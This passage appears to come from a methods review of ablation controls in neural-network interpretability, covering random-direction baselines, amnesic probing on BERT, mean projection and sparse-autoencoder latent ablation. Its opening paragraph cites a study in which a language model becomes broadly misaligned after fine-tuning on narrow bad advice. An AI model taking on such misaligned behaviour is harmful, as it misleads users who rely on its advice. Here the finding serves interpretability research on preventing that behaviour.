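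The weakness of the control matters most when removing the chosen subspace might have broader effects than researchers intend. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a language model that becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. Removing a "persona" subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked learning more generally. The random subspace could hardly test this, because Nadaf extracted four directions per domain from a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, and four random directions would contain about 0.08% of the variance.

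### Memorising networks and selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to compare whole networks. They trained image classifiers on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them. They then set neurons (or whole feature maps, in convolutional networks) to zero one after another and tracked accuracy on the training data. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs with true labels, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

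The researchers removed the neurons in ten random orders so that the results did not depend on which neurons went first. Each step still removed a neuron axis rather than a random direction. To test random directions, they added noise to all neurons at once, scaled to each neuron's variance. Memorising networks were again more sensitive to this noise. The scaling only partly matches the covariance, since it follows the variance of each neuron but ignores correlations between neurons.

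The experiments show that memorising networks depend more on single directions, both neurons and random directions. They don't show whether a neuron matters more than a random direction, because the researchers never removed the two under matched conditions.

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether easily interpreted neurons matter more than others. They measured how selective each neuron was for one class of image:

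$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. Selectivity hardly predicted how much the loss rose when they removed the neuron. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on small photographs, where early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship.

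This is good evidence against treating selectivity as a sign of importance to the network overall, but weaker evidence that selective neurons are unimportant for their own class. A ReLU neuron that fires on only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is already zero on all other images, so zeroing it can affect only about 0.1% of the test set. The neuron could be essential for that class, and zeroing it would still barely change the average loss. Class selectivity is also only one kind of interpretability, and the researchers did not test selectivity for simpler features such as textures or parts.

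### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) made removing random directions a standard part of a test for language models. The test examines whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech when it predicts words, or merely contains information about them. The procedure trains a linear classifier to read the property from the activations, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. The control removes the same number of random directions.

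The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after removing directions from its final layer, which has 768 dimensions. Accuracy was about 94% beforehand, because in this version of the test BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions | Accuracy with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
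| Part of speech, fine-grained | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions, a third of the space, lowered it by less than five. A classifier could read phrase boundaries with about 85% accuracy, but removing them did not lower performance.

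The last column shows a second control, which tests selectivity in a different sense, that is, whether the procedure removed only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave each token's correct label back to the model as an extra vector and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered for every property except dependency, so the 738 directions removed for dependency must have contained other useful information. The retraining makes this control somewhat lenient. When they added labels to intact activations and retrained, accuracy rose by three or four points, which helps explain why several restored scores exceed 94%.

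Removing so many directions also makes the random control uninformative. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the procedure removed 820 directions for dependency, more than the layer has dimensions. Accuracy was 4.67% whether the removed directions were fitted or random, because there was nothing left to distinguish the two.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, from the average activation of all other tokens to the average for tokens with that label.

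| Property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | Repeated classifiers | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | Repeated classifiers | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, coarse | Repeated classifiers | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
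| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With repeated classifiers, random removal now did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Mean projection supports the original conclusion that BERT uses all three, but removing dependency information this way causes a drop of about 15 points instead of 87. Most of the original drop probably came from damage to other information.

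The new comparison has the opposite weakness, because 41 random directions contain only about 5% of the variance in a 768-dimensional space, and directions between class averages probably contain much more. So with the number of directions matched, removing random ones destroyed nearly everything with one method and almost nothing with the other.

A single random draw can also mislead. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, keeping a few random directions and deleting everything else. With as few as three directions kept, accuracy sometimes matched the original model's and sometimes fell far below it. The study criticises amnesic probing for relying on a single random baseline, which could by chance make a relevant property look irrelevant.

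### Controls that remove as much

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the size of the change instead of the number of directions. They studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, and removed the direction between its average text embedding and its average image embedding. Removing it at one early layer lowered accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on Boolean logic by 5.6 points.

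The control subtracted a random direction from each token's activations, scaled to make as large a change as the real ablation. Across the first eight layers, the real ablation hurt spatial tasks 15.2 points more than logic tasks. For 20 random directions, the same difference averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none reached 15.2.

Subtracting the same amount along a random direction rules out the size of the disturbance as an explanation, but the control then becomes a kind of random steering instead of a removal. If an activation scores 10 on the chosen direction and 0.2 on the random one, subtracting 10 units of the random direction leaves a score of −9.8 on it, whereas removing it would leave zero. A stricter control would remove something else that the activations actually contain.

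Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) built such a control in *Context or Knowledge*. They gave language models a document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's knowledge. A model stores vectors, called keys and values, for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. When the researchers copied these vectors for the question and answer from a run with a relevant document into a run with an irrelevant one, or the reverse, the model's report switched every time, even though both runs had the same question and answer, word for word.

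The researchers then made the same copy but reset the components along certain fitted directions to their values before the copy. This is a third kind of ablation, which replaces a component with its value from another run instead of zero or the mean. Only 1.1% of reports switched in OLMo-3-7B, and none in Qwen3-8B. When they reset random directions instead, 100% still switched in both models, but this is a weak comparison because the random directions held at most 0.8% of the squared difference between the two runs, while the fitted ones held 12% to 36%.

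A fairer comparison used the leading principal components of the differences, excluding the fitted direction, adding components until they held at least as much of the difference on the fitting data as the fitted direction did. This typically took between 3 and 186 components instead of one direction. When these components were reset, 100% of reports still switched in OLMo and 94.7% in Qwen. On new facts in Qwen, the matched components held more of the difference than the fitted directions did, so the amount removed cannot explain the gap. This is much better evidence than a comparison with isotropic directions, although it covers one narrow task and two fairly small models.

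Ablating an SAE latent differs slightly from removing a direction, because it subtracts only the latent's own contribution, z_j d_j, and leaves whatever other latents contribute along the same direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated latents in Gemma-2-2B that were active on nearly all examples of a task. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to pairs of arbitrary words, and the model had to find a pair in a new list and give its label. On examples the model had originally answered correctly, removing nine latents of a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar firing rates and strengths left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 random sets.

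Removing the selected latents did more damage than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, but the gap varied widely. Where it was smallest, accuracy was 95.7% with the selected latents removed and 98.3% with random ones removed. The random latents probably didn't fire at quite the same rate as the selected ones, because the researchers had already selected every latent that met their threshold for being active across the task.

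Matching latents one by one doesn't ensure that the total amount removed is the same. Two latents of strength 1 have a combined vector of length 1.41 if their decoder vectors are perpendicular, but 1.73 if the cosine between them is 0.5. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) handles this by adding latents to the control set in random order until their combined vector is about as long as that of the tested set.

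A baseline of random neuron sets needs many draws because a few neurons matter far more than the rest. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared 16 chosen sets with 320 random sets of the same size. By the end of the model's training, eight of the 16 chosen sets each did more damage when removed than any random set did. The spread in damage among random sets kept growing as the researchers drew more of them, because occasional sets included a neuron the model depended on heavily. Measuring the gap in standard deviations would therefore be unreliable here, and it is safer to count how many random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one.

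Even a well-matched ablation can miss a latent's role if the model has a substitute. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed latents that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. In one family of SAEs, however, the word's rank among possible next words returned to within a factor of two of its original value 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues attribute this to redundancy.
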